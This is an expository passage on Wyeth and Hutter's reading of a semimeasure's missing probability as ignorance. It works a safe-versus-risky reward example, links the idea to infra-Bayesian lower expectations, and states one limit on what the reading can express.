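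Wyeth and Hutter argue that the probability a semimeasure leaves unassigned can be interpreted as total ignorance about what comes next, and that this is just as natural as interpreting it as the chance that the sequence ends. On this reading, the semimeasure represents all measures that give every event at least as much probability as it does. For example, if it gives a 0 probability 2/3 and a 1 probability 1/6, the probability of a 0 can be anything from 2/3 to 5/6.

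The interpretation of the missing probability can affect decisions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses between two actions in every round. The safe action always earns 1. The risky action earns 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward in round t has weight 2^(−t), so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability means that rewards stop, always choosing the risky action is worth only 2/3. But if it means ignorance, and every reward must be 1 or 2, the worst case is a reward of 1 in each remaining round. Always choosing the risky action is then worth at least 4/3, so it is the better choice.

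This calculation uses the lower expectation, as infra-Bayesianism does. Wyeth and Hutter show that a program can approximate this value from below under broad conditions, but that this is not always possible when the missing probability is interpreted as death. They caution that treating missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and they leave open whether some form of normalization has a better philosophical basis.

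Their interpretation adds no hypotheses to M, and it cannot express that every even bit is 0 while the odd bits can be anything. A semimeasure can allow an odd bit to be anything only by assigning probability 0 to both values. It then has no probability left for later bits, so the set it represents allows them to be anything too, including a 1 in an even position.
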